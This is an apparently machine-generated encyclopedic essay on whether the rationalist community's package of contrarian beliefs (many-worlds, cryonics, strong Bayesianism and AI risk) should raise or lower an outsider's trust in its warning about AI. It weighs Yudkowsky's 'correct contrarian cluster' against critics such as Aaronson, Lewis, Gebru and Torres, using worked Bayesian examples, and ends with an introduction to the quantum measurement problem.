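# Many-worlds, cryonics, Bayesianism and AI risk: what a community's package of unorthodox beliefs says about its credibility

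## What the beliefs are and who holds them

The rationalist community is a loose network of readers and writers that formed in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and later around their offshoots. Its members were among the first to argue at length for AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many of them also held that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is plainly true, that probability theory can settle questions that scientific practice leaves open, and that it is worth paying for cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival.

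Each of these four beliefs was contrarian when the community adopted it, meaning that most relevant experts rejected it or held it with much less confidence. Outsiders have drawn opposite conclusions from the package. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's most influential writer, suggested that true contrarian beliefs tend to occur in the same people, and called such a group a "correct contrarian cluster". Critics instead attribute the combination of beliefs to a shared bias.

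### The community

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog. According to its *About* page, it had a few dozen authors, but most posts came from Yudkowsky and from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The blog's theme was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and the belief that one has already corrected for these biases. Because the founders chose overconfidence as their subject, it is fair to judge them on how well they avoid it.

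The blog was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. A post announcing its launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), listed five of its first contributors as transhumanist thinkers: Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their biology, including ageing and death. Hanson's interest in cryonics was public before the blog existed. A 2003 article in *Fortune* described him as a believer in it and noted that his ideas had some following among the extropians, an earlier transhumanist circle on the internet, according to his profile on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI safety research.

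Yudkowsky's concern with AI also predates the blog. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says he founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its current name in 2013. The institute's original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system's values might not match human ones, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the problem. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case to a general audience in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

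A very long series of essays turned a few bloggers into a community. Yudkowsky recalls writing a post a day on human rationality from August 2007 to May 2009, when Overcoming Bias drew around a quarter of a million page views a month. Readers call these essays, along with others from 2006 to 2009, the Sequences. They cover evidence, evolution, the use of words, physics and ethics, among other subjects. An edited selection, published as an ebook in 2015, contains 333 essays in six books, according to LessWrong's *Rationality* entry.

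LessWrong opened in February 2009, seeded with Yudkowsky's posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Some of the first users came from SL4, a transhumanist mailing list that Yudkowsky set up around 2001, according to a history on the Alignment Forum. The site was busiest from 2011 to 2013, then declined so far that some users declared it dead. A team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017, and activity recovered, according to the team's own *A Brief History of LessWrong*.

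The history page on LessWrong explains why Yudkowsky turned to teaching. On SL4 he had grown frustrated with people who he thought could not think straight, and his attempts to teach them Bayes' theorem had failed. He withdrew to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he wanted. He then set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required, hoping to find and train researchers. Most readers therefore got both the general lessons in rationality and the concern about AI from Yudkowsky, who meant the lessons partly to recruit people to work on AI safety.

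In *Book Review*, a 2019 post about Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, the computer scientist Aaronson points out that the community has no oath or creed and hardly any membership. He could not remember AI risk ever coming up at the LessWrong meetups he had attended in Austin. Aaronson had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, but for years he regarded their worry about AI as a distraction from climate change. The package describes a tendency that is strongest in the founding writers, and surveys of LessWrong's readers show only partial agreement with it.

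### The four beliefs

**Many-worlds** is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, a mathematical object that can cover several outcomes at once, although any measurement shows only one of them. Students usually learn the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single result. In many-worlds, the wavefunction never collapses, and every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world.

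Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and many-worlds is a respectable minority view among them. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reports that of 33 people polled at a 2011 conference on quantum foundations, 42 per cent preferred the Copenhagen interpretation and 18 per cent many-worlds. So small a poll proves little by itself, but a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, to which more than 1,100 researchers replied, had similar results. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36 per cent favoured Copenhagen and 15 per cent many-worlds. Only 24 per cent of the respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances.

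Yudkowsky was much surer than that. In his May 2008 essay *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, he starts from the simple laws that seem to govern every small system physicists have tested, and asks what general rule one should infer from them. According to the summary reproduced by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, he concludes that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence" and that the argument should have ended fifty years earlier. He thought new physical evidence could reopen the question but saw no particular reason to expect any. He differs from physicists mainly in his degree of certainty, since a sizeable minority of them also prefer many-worlds.

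**Cryonics** is the practice of cooling a person soon after legal death to a temperature at which decay practically stops, and storing the body or head in the hope that medicine will one day repair both the original cause of death and the damage from the procedure. Nobody has yet revived a person stored this way. Cryobiologists, who study what cold does to living tissue, have mostly kept their distance from the practice. For neuroscientists, the crucial question is whether the preserved brain still contains the structures that carry memory and personality. Cryonics is partly a bet as well as a belief about biology, because a supporter need only think revival likely enough to justify the price.

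**Strong Bayesianism.** Bayes' theorem is a rule of probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. Strong Bayesianism is the view that probability theory is the standard for all rational belief and can settle questions that scientific practice leaves open. A strong Bayesian may therefore decide between two theories before any experiment has distinguished them, for instance because one is simpler. Philosophers of science disagree about how much of scientific reasoning probability theory captures. Many who think it captures a great deal regard it as an account of why science works rather than a rival to scientific method.

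**AI risk.** *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement from the institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. If machines one day become smart enough to make themselves smarter, they will then find further improvements to make, and the process could soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The danger comes from a further claim, that a superhuman system whose values differ from human ones might wipe people out as a by-product of pursuing something else. Aaronson compares this to what humans did to mammoths and moas.

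AI researchers had looked at this argument by 2009 and were mostly unpersuaded. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, their main scientific society, had convened a panel of leading figures the year before, and it met at Asilomar, California, in the month LessWrong opened. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these concerns suggested outreach to explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But its members also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". About five years later, in the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings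 had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

### Credence, likelihood ratio and deference

Suppose a friend has recommended two restaurants that turned out to be good, and now recommends a third. How much should you trust the new recommendation?

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 that your friend is a good judge of restaurants, and that a good judge's tips turn out well 80 per cent of the time and a poor judge's 50 per cent. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. One successful tip has a ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6, and two separate successes have a ratio of 1.6 times 1.6, or 2.56. After two successes, your odds that the friend is a good judge rise from 1:1 to 2.56:1, which is a credence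 of about 0.72. The chance that the third restaurant is good also rises, from 0.65 to about 0.72. If the first meal had been bad, its ratio would have been 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, and your credence in the friend would have dropped to about 0.29.

If you book a table at a restaurant because a friend recommended it, without looking at the menu, you are deferring to your friend. Deference means moving your credence towards someone else's because of who they are, without checking their argument. It isn't irrational, and people have to defer to doctors and bridge engineers every day.

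The calculation assumed that the two successes were independent. If the first two restaurants share a kitchen, so that they are either both good or both bad, you learn nothing new from the second good meal. The likelihood ratio stays at 1.6, and your credence in the friend is about 0.62. Likewise, two bad meals from the same kitchen should count against the friend only once.

### The outsider's problem

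An outsider who cannot assess the rationalists' argument about AI cannot assess the other beliefs in the package either, and knows only that most experts disagree with them. People with good judgment sometimes disagree with experts, because experts make mistakes, but people with poor judgment do so more often. Whether the package should raise or lower trust in the warning about AI depends on how much more often, and on how reliable the experts are on each subject. Chivers had a similar question and, according to Aaronson, wanted to know whether the rationalists were just a nerdy doomsday cult or had some real chance of being right about AI. People who argue about this tend to confuse three questions that need separate answers.

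If many-worlds is the correct account of quantum mechanics, its early adherents deserve some credit for seeing it. But nobody can yet tell whether it is correct, since the standard interpretations make broadly the same predictions and physicists have not agreed on a test. It is easier to judge whether someone held a belief with more confidence than the evidence allowed. Yudkowsky may have been too sure of many-worlds in 2008 even if it is true. Conversely, a person who gives cryonic revival a chance of a few per cent and buys a contract has not misjudged the odds merely because revival never comes.

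Much of the readership probably did not reach these beliefs independently. The list of essays in Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* has nine under the heading "Many Worlds", followed soon afterwards by a series on rationality and science with titles such as "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?" and "Faster Than Science". Yudkowsky used quantum mechanics as his worked example of a question where Bayesian reasoning gets ahead of scientific practice. A reader convinced of both many-worlds and Bayesianism had in effect accepted one argument, so a thousand such readers should not be counted as a thousand independent judgments. The founders are a harder case. Hanson's belief in cryonics was on record three years before Overcoming Bias began, so he did not get it from the blog. But he and Yudkowsky moved in the same transhumanist circles, and an earlier common source would explain their agreement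 just as well as independent reasoning would.

A companion belief is a belief in the package that the argument for AI risk does not use as a premise. Many-worlds and cryonics are clear examples, since Good's reasoning about self-improving machines is no stronger or weaker if many-worlds is false and cryonics cannot work. Strong Bayesianism is also a companion belief, because one can accept each step of the argument without it. It is more relevant than the other two, however, because it bears on how confident anyone may be about an event that has never happened.

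A mistake about one of the other beliefs therefore doesn't weaken the argument for AI risk itself. It counts only against the people who vouch for the argument, so it matters only to readers who rely on their word. "Argument Screens Off Authority", an essay in the Sequences, sets out the principle that a person's standing adds little once one can examine the reasons directly. A reader who can follow the case for AI risk step by step has little use for the rationalists' views on physics. Most people lack the ability or the time to do that, so the record of the people who make the case is some of the little evidence they have.

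## Two opposite readings of the same package

Yudkowsky set out the favourable reading of the package in two LessWrong posts in December 2009. He used one to propose a way to find true but unpopular ideas by looking at who believes them, and the other to explain why such ideas tend to get a bad name. His critics also observe that one group holds many odd beliefs, but they conclude that the group forms its beliefs badly.

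### A poll to find the right contrarians

*The Correct Contrarian Cluster* begins with conspiracy theorists. Yudkowsky thought that someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, though he had no experiment to cite. He reasoned that some character traits make people willing to state unpopular opinions, so someone who states one will probably state others. He called the common element a "c-factor", with c for contrarian. He said a statistical analysis would prove him wrong if it showed that contrarian ideas fell into separate ideologies that did not correlate with each other.

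Belief in many-worlds could come from this general factor or from careful reasoning. Yudkowsky describes two people who believe in it. One learns enough physics and probability theory to see why supporters call many-worlds the simpler theory, and judges that the physicists who mock it do not deserve trust. The other thinks many-worlds means that everything imaginable exists somewhere, and likes the idea of a world where Jesus is Batman. Both would give the same answer in a survey, but the first got there by habits that work on other questions too, and is more likely to be an atheist. The second is more likely to believe in homeopathy. People like the first make up the correct contrarian cluster.

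What we can infer from a stranger's belief in many-worlds therefore depends on how common the two types are among believers. Suppose, for illustration, that careful students are right about 60 per cent of the contrarian views they hold, and enthusiasts about 10 per cent. If 70 of every 100 believers in many-worlds are careful students, a believer's next contrarian view has a 45 per cent chance of being right. The chance falls to 25 per cent if only 30 are careful students.

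Yudkowsky proposed a large poll to tell the types apart. The organisers would ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian views, including some whose truth is uncertain, and see which views go together. To identify the correct cluster, they would need to include contrarian questions to which they already knew the answer. He could think of only three "slam-dunks": atheism, many-worlds and the rejection of philosophical zombies, which are imagined beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. He left out cryonics because it also depends on values and on guesses about society. He considered natural selection certain enough, but the wrong kind of controversy for the purpose.

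Yudkowsky's example of what the poll could do is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a tabletop apparatus near room temperature. He said he would look into it more deeply if people who gave the right answers on all three anchors turned out to be much more likely than other contrarians to think it real. He also suggested a cheaper version, which was to phone a thousand economists, ask whether they had a strong opinion on many-worlds, and see whether those who accepted many-worlds also forecast the economy differently. For the full data he suggested singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the few patterns that best account for a large table of answers. It had worked well for predicting how Netflix customers would rate films, and he wanted to see whether it would reveal a "correctness factor".

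The cold fusion example shows how little Yudkowsky expected from the method. Gregory Lewis, a critic of the community, put his credence in cold fusion at about 1 in 100,000. Even if the poll result were ten times more likely if cold fusion is real than if it isn't, his credence would rise only to about 1 in 10,000. That might justify an afternoon of reading. If an outsider concluded that AI will probably escape human control because believers in many-worlds think so, they would be relying on the method far more than Yudkowsky did.

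Yudkowsky also did not want the poll to replace argument. Hanson had suggested judging contrarians by outside indicators, such as the general excuse they give for disagreeing with the establishment. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work and preferred to examine the arguments, writing that "meta should be spice, not meat". He did take notice when contrarians said that a field had ignored its own carefully gathered experimental results for decades. He added that he made no such charge about AI, so he could not use that excuse himself.

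Still, he thought that people already run a rough version of the poll in their heads when they notice that many clever people give cryonics better odds than the public does. An outsider who trusts the warning about AI because the people behind it seem clever and independent does the same.

### Why a true idea can get a bad name

The companion post, "Contrarian Status Catch-22", grew out of a disagreement with Aaronson that had begun the year before. In *The bullet-swallowers*, posted in May 2008, Aaronson asked what many-worlds has in common with libertarianism, since the same people seemed to like both. He named David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, and several writers at Overcoming Bias, and admitted that his sample was small. Both doctrines start from premises that almost all educated people accept, quantum mechanics and introductory economics, and reach conclusions that most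 educated people reject or find puzzling.

To bite the bullet is to accept an unwelcome conclusion because it follows from something one already believes. Aaronson's bullet-swallower does this gladly and thinks people who hold back are cowards. A bullet-dodger takes an absurd conclusion as a hint that the reasoning has left something out, makes a note of it and moves on. The bullet-swallowers were right about Darwinism and the abolition of slavery. But some of the best physicists of the nineteenth century reasoned that light waves needed an aether to travel in, and later, extremely clever people were sure that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. Aaronson thought it would have been wise to doubt these conclusions even without finding the flaw.

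Aaronson's analogy is to Taylor series, which approximate a function near a chosen point by adding up powers of the distance from that point. For the natural logarithm near 1, the series begins (x − 1) − (x − 1)²/2 + (x − 1)³/3. At x = 1.1 these three terms give 0.09533, close to the true value of 0.09531. At x = 3 the true value is about 1.10, but the running totals start 2, 0, 2.67, −1.33, 5.07, and the swings keep growing. The series for the sine function, by contrast, gives the right answer at any distance. Someone who has seen only values near the starting point cannot tell which kind of function it is. He wrote that whether the bullet-swallowers are right depends on whether the world is like the sine or the logarithm.

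Good's argument about self-improving machines is similar. It starts from the modest premise that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own design, and reaches conclusions far beyond anything anyone had observed when the community took it up. Someone inclined to follow arguments to the end would therefore accept both many-worlds and AI risk, even though neither belief supports the other, and might do so whether or not the conclusions are true.

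In 2009 Aaronson and Yudkowsky recorded a conversation about quantum mechanics. Near the end, Aaronson said he was uncomfortable not with many-worlds but with "the air of satisfaction that often comes with it". It sounded to Yudkowsky as if Aaronson was granting the theory and objecting to the people who believe it, and Yudkowsky based a general account on the remark.

Suppose a strange idea is true. Its simplicity and the evidence for it attract some people, while its strangeness puts others off. The first to support it in public will be those who care least about fitting in. They will say it is very probable, because they think it is, and they will seem arrogant because they speak without the caution that senior people expect. If these traits are lasting, the same people will also support other odd ideas, such as cryonics or libertarianism. Anyone who later takes up the idea will be associated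 with these early supporters, so cautious people stay away. Yudkowsky called this a catch-22 because the nonconformity that brings a true idea its first supporters also keeps others from joining them.

One reader suggested that contrarians should therefore try to look normal in every other respect. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't do it if he tried for a hundred years.

The catch-22 gives an outsider a reason not to dismiss AI risk merely because its first advocates held other odd beliefs, since a true warning would also have started among such people. But another reader pointed out that the same process operates when the idea is false. If true and false odd ideas both begin among nonconformists, starting there has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should neither raise nor lower one's credence in AI risk.

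It also fits Aaronson badly, although he inspired it. In the recorded conversation, he called all the interpretations of quantum mechanics lousy and many-worlds less lousy than the others. His doubt was about the evidence. He compared physicists to people around 1700 arguing about where life came from, who might have considered God, beings from another planet and sheer accident, and settled on accident as the least bad theory because nobody had yet thought of natural selection. A reader of the catch-22 post likewise said that Aaronson thought many-worlds was possible but disliked hearing people treat it as certain.

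### Who chose the anchors

The poll works only if the anchors are right, and Yudkowsky accepted this. A reader asked how many-worlds could be a slam-dunk for people who cannot follow the mathematics, given that many who can follow it disagree. In his reply under *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, Yudkowsky said that respondents could reach the answer by doing the mathematics or by trusting the right physicists, but that the anchors "do have to be true". Only a minority of physicists favour many-worlds. If it is false, people who share Yudkowsky's mistake would score higher, and anyone relying on the poll would trust their other opinions more as a result.

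The test is even more circular for an outsider trying to judge the rationalist community. The outsider wants to know whether people who were so sure of many-worlds have good judgment, but the test counts being sure of many-worlds as a sign of good judgment. Yudkowsky saw a related weakness in his three anchors, which are all rather logical and formal and don't resemble a question about diet. He considered adding slightly less certain ones, such as the worthlessness of Rorschach inkblot tests, but each addition raised the chance that one of the anchors was wrong.

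Better anchors exist. Readers of the post argued at length about whether a vehicle driven only by the wind can travel downwind faster than the wind. Most people's intuition is that it can't. One reader, who had sailed downwind hundreds of times, insisted on this for many messages, then tried to write out a proof and ended up proving the opposite. The question sounds like a crank's, but anyone can settle it with careful physics or by building the cart. Twenty such questions would measure how well a respondent can overrule a false intuition, and the results wouldn't depend on the pollster's opinions about quantum mechanics. They would still reveal little about the respondent's judgment on questions that nobody can yet settle, which is what an outsider wants to know about.

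A cluster of beliefs can also form because people read the same author. One reader complained that by publishing his anchors, Yudkowsky was encouraging his followers to signal agreement with him. The reply was that one obviously wouldn't poll LessWrong readers with those questions. That would protect the poll but exclude the community whose judgment is at issue.

Another reader noted that a view can be contrarian in society at large but ordinary where its holder works. He thought libertarian opinions were dominant in the economics department at George Mason University, and asked whether Hanson was a contrarian or a conformist there. Hanson accepted the point and said the poll should record whom respondents know as well as what they think. If people who know each other agree much more often than strangers do, the beliefs cluster among friends, and the clustering may have little to do with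 a talent for being right.

Aaronson's observation has the same problem. When a reader asked what had prompted *The bullet-swallowers*, he said he had been reading Yudkowsky's essays on many-worlds and Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* in the same week. Caplan, an economist at George Mason, is a colleague of Hanson's. The link Aaronson noticed between many-worlds and libertarianism may partly reflect the fact that the two authors moved in the same circle. Another reader suggested science fiction as the common cause, and Aaronson agreed that it might explain much of the correlation.

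Vanity could also produce a cluster of unorthodox beliefs. *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, a 2010 LessWrong post, compares opinions to displays of wealth. The newly rich show off their money to distinguish themselves from the poor, while old families avoid showing off to distinguish themselves from the newly rich. Similarly, when most people hold the obvious view, someone can look clever by holding a subtler one, whether or not it is correct. Intelligent people who all did this would share a set of unusual beliefs without being any more accurate than other people.

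Even a real talent might not carry over from one subject to another. Many-worlds is a question about how to interpret well-tested equations, whereas AI risk depends on how engineers will build machines that did not exist in 2009, and on what companies and governments will do with them. Yudkowsky kept cryonics off his list of anchors because it involved guesses about society, and AI risk involves at least as many. So by his own reasoning, the anchors come from a different kind of subject than AI risk, which is the one an outsider cares about. Aaronson's examples of intelligent people who went wrong include Einstein and Bertrand Russell. He probably had in mind their mistake about world government, a subject outside the work that had made them famous.

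A commenter under the catch-22 post argued that people who are smug about one contrarian belief usually have several, and that their average accuracy across all of them would be far too low to justify the smugness. The commenter expected this to hold even for very intelligent contrarians, and asked whether anyone had data on the smug contrarians of a century ago. Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, disagreed. He thought that clever contrarians of that period had done well if their contemporaries could not fault their arguments, but admitted that the claim needed detailed cases. Neither offered any, so the exchange settles little.

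Hanson's published position is closer to the critics' than one might expect from a founder of the community. *Is my view contrarian?* (2014) quotes him as writing that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. He added that honest contrarians should admit that neutral outsiders ought to give most such views a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to warrant a closer look. Contrarians who want a higher probability than that, he wrote, should point to strong outside signs that contrarians of their type tend to be right. In *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, Hanson sorts contrarians by motive and thinks those who follow "contrary vibes" are wrong more often.

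### One cause for many mistakes

Gregory Lewis made the most careful version of the unfavourable argument in a 2017 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and its membership overlaps with the rationalist community. Lewis wrote as a member of the movement, and was then working on the risk of catastrophic pandemics. He argues that people should give their own impression of a question no more weight than that of anyone equally well informed, and that they should usually give more weight to experts than to either.

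The relevant part of Lewis's argument starts from an observation by the novelist Michael Crichton. A newspaper reader finds an article on his own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and trusts what the same newspaper prints about the Middle East. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. Lewis concludes that if a physicist, a film-maker and an expert on the Middle East each find the newspaper wrong on their own subject, they should be suspicious of it in general.

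He thought that much of the rationalists' and effective altruists' work was like that newspaper. It impresses members, who know little about the fields it touches, while specialists in those fields tend to call it misguided or elementary. The members can find fault with each specialist, but when someone speaks badly of every former partner, listeners eventually wonder about the speaker. General ignorance combined with overconfidence would explain all the bad reviews at once.

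The strength of this evidence depends on the number of separate complaints. Suppose a specialist would dismiss a competent amateur's work 30 per cent of the time and an incompetent amateur's work 60 per cent of the time. Each dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of incompetence. Four independent dismissals have a combined ratio of 16, which lowers a credence of 0.5 that the amateur is competent to about 0.06.

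The complaints that reach an outsider are a biased sample, because specialists who find nothing wrong rarely write about it. Some specialists also have their own doctrine to defend. Lewis declined to give examples and listed only the subjects on which he kept seeing the problem, including many-worlds, free will, zombies and macroeconomics. Yudkowsky wrote the community's standard treatments of several of these, so complaints about those subjects are evidence about his habits, and about his readers only to the extent that they took his word.

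Amateurs who disagree with specialists usually argue that the specialists are biased. Lewis responds by asking the amateur, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political prejudices is not enough if amateur economists have them too. The bias must affect the specialists but not the critic, and it must be large enough to outweigh the specialists' greater knowledge. Even drug companies' research leans somewhat towards the truth, he argues, because although they badly want their trials to succeed, a favourable result is easier to get if the drug works. He also observes that most crackpots have a story about why the establishment refuses to listen. The catch-22 can serve as such a story, since it attributes resistance to an idea to status rather than to the idea's merits.

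Lewis also complained that the community's members preach independent judgment to the world but agree among themselves, to the point of "fawning obeisance", with a few people they treat as thought leaders. In his example, Adam puts the probability of some claim at 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie, each working alone, put it at 0.4. The average is 0.53. If Beatrice and Charlie instead hear Adam's figure first and each move halfway to it, they both report 0.6, and an outsider who averages the three figures gets 0.67. The average is higher without any new evidence because Adam's opinion has been counted twice. Lewis recommends that people report what they would believe on their own reasoning separately from what they believe after listening to others.

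If he is right about the deference, an outsider learns little more from the number of rationalists who worry about AI than from the opinions of the few people they follow. He granted that the best-known contrarians do better than chance, though he thought they were wrong more often than right. He was arguing about how confident people should be, so his essay doesn't show that the worry about AI is mistaken.

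### The package as an ideology

Other critics trace the beliefs to shared hopes. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together seven ideologies whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Cosmists want humanity to merge with technology and spread through space, and longtermists hold that making the far future go well is a key moral priority.

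Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members, money and a picture of utopia. They trace the movements back to early twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to perfect the human stock, and say that the same ambition led to the race to build machines that match or surpass people at every intellectual task. In their view, the fear that such a machine will kill everyone belongs to the bundle as much as the hope that it will bring paradise, and both distract from the harm that existing AI systems do to workers and minorities. They recommend that engineers build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can test a machine for safety if it is supposed to do everything.

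Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, makes a related argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires' plans to settle space, the expectation of an intelligence explosion and the hope of living forever all belong to one creed of salvation through technology. He thinks the creed appeals to people because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve and promises believers freedom from all limits, including death.

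These accounts are right that the founders came out of transhumanist circles, and the wish to escape death is an obvious motive for cryonics. But that wish doesn't explain many-worlds well, since the theory offers nobody a longer life and has supporters among physicists with no interest in transhumanism. One reader of the catch-22 post did like many-worlds because it allowed for "quantum immortality", the notion that a person always survives in some branch of the world, and another reader warned against confusing what would be nice with what is true. For most believers, the bullet-swallowing temperament seems to explain many-worlds better, and the transhumanist dream seems to explain cryonics better. If so, the package has at least two causes, and the critics who blame a single bias are simplifying.

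Becker fits neither reading well. His earlier book, *What Is Real?* (2018), is a history of quantum physics in which he argues that the Copenhagen interpretation owed much of its dominance to personality and circumstance, and he treats many-worlds and other rivals sympathetically. He thinks most physicists accepted their standard view too quickly, but he also thinks the fear of superhuman AI is baseless. If people with unorthodox views on quantum mechanics were generally good at spotting neglected truths, we might expect him to take that fear more seriously, though he is only one example.

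### What follows from explaining a belief

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of how people came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about a molecule, but benzene is still a ring. Likewise, AI may be dangerous even if someone fears it because he grew up on science fiction. A defender of the community can make this reply to Gebru and Torres, and to Becker, whenever they argue that the belief is false because of its history.

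The reply helps readers less if they rely on the rationalists' word, because the origin of the belief affects how much that word is worth as evidence. If transhumanist hopes and fears fully explained the founders' warning about AI, the warning would be worthless as testimony. Suppose those hopes and fears would have led the founders to warn with a probability of 0.9 whether or not AI was dangerous. The likelihood ratio of the warning is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so an outsider who started with a credence of 0.1 that AI is dangerous should stay at 0.1.

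It would not make the warning count against AI risk. The credence would drop below 0.1 only if the founders were more likely to raise the alarm when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and it is hard to see why they would be. Explanations are also seldom complete. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superhuman AI and changed his mind within about three years. His enthusiasm is easier to predict from the ideology than his alarm is, so the argument may have helped change his mind. The same caution applies when his side explains why others disagree. Even if status explains why some physicists avoid many-worlds, they may still be right to avoid it.

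Defenders of the community also object that the bundle groups together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here. MIRI wants AI development to stop, while other people whom critics put under the same heading want it to go as fast as possible, so a shared ideology explains neither position. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008 about whether a single machine could outgrow the rest of the world in a short time, which Hanson thought very unlikely. Lewis, who belongs to effective altruism, wrote one of the sharpest criticisms of its overconfidence.

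Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that the quarrelling parties nearly all agree that superhuman AI is possible and that its arrival would decide humanity's future. A shared culture could well explain why they took that idea seriously when most AI researchers did not. But the history of the movements does not help to judge whether the idea is correct, because that depends on the machines.

### How critics use the record

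Critics were citing the package against Yudkowsky years before most people had heard of AI risk. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered one of them, Chris Hallquist, in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. By Alexander's account, Hallquist charged that Yudkowsky considered the case for many-worlds conclusive, thought some philosophical problems were so easy that philosophers must be fools, was certain that cryonics would work, and accused dietary science of killing millions. Alexander believed that Hallquist had misrepresented Yudkowsky, but conceded that the many-worlds charge was potentially the strongest. The charges about many-worlds and cryonics concern how sure Yudkowsky was.

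The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has doubts about the whole genre. In *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* he lists several views popular in these circles, including Hanson's claim that medicine does little for health and Caplan's that education does not work. A very clever person defends such a view at length, others object, and the reader is left unsure what to think. He argues that these views catch on for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true. A blogger who concludes that the textbooks are right about sleep will not get many readers. The contrarian beliefs that reach an outsider have therefore been selected for being interesting, which is a reason for caution even when each author is honest and able.

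Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book have brought this style of criticism to a wider audience. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual. Sigal Samuel reviewed it for *Vox* under a headline that called its central claim a worldview, not an argument. "Worldview" is fair insofar as people who share the authors' background will find more of their premises natural. The Scientology comparison describes how the book feels to an unsympathetic outsider but doesn't identify where its reasoning fails.

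A critic can hold Yudkowsky's record against him without going that far. Bentham's Bulldog had earlier written a long attack titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He singled Yudkowsky out partly because so many influential people listen to him, and partly because he was tired of hearing rationalists repeat Yudkowsky's views on consciousness. He wanted readers to stop taking Yudkowsky's word for things. But in the same essay he called AI "a genuine risk" and said that Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by warning about it.

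## Many-worlds quantum mechanics

Many-worlds is the easiest of these beliefs to use in testing the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident, because he stated how confident he was and gave his reasons step by step. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics differently do the same calculations but disagree about what happens during a measurement.

### One particle and one detector

An electron has a property called spin. A detector that measures it along a chosen direction always gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of both states, which physicists write as a|up⟩ + b|down⟩. The numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Under the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If |a|² is 1/3, about a third of a large batch of such electrons will give the result "up".

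Between measurements, the wavefunction changes as the Schrödinger equation prescribes. The equation is linear, which means that the future of a superposition is simply the sum of the futures of its parts. Consider a detector that starts out ready, ends up showing "up" when it meets an electron with spin up, and ends up showing "down" when it meets one with spin down. For an electron in a superposition, linearity then gives

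(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩) |ready⟩ → a|up⟩ |shows up⟩ + b|down⟩ |shows down⟩

The detector is now also in a superposition. If a person reads the display, the same reasoning applies to her brain, and the wavefunction contains one version of her who saw "up" and another who saw "down". Yet nobody has seen a detector show both. Physicists call this conflict between the equation and experience the measurement problem.

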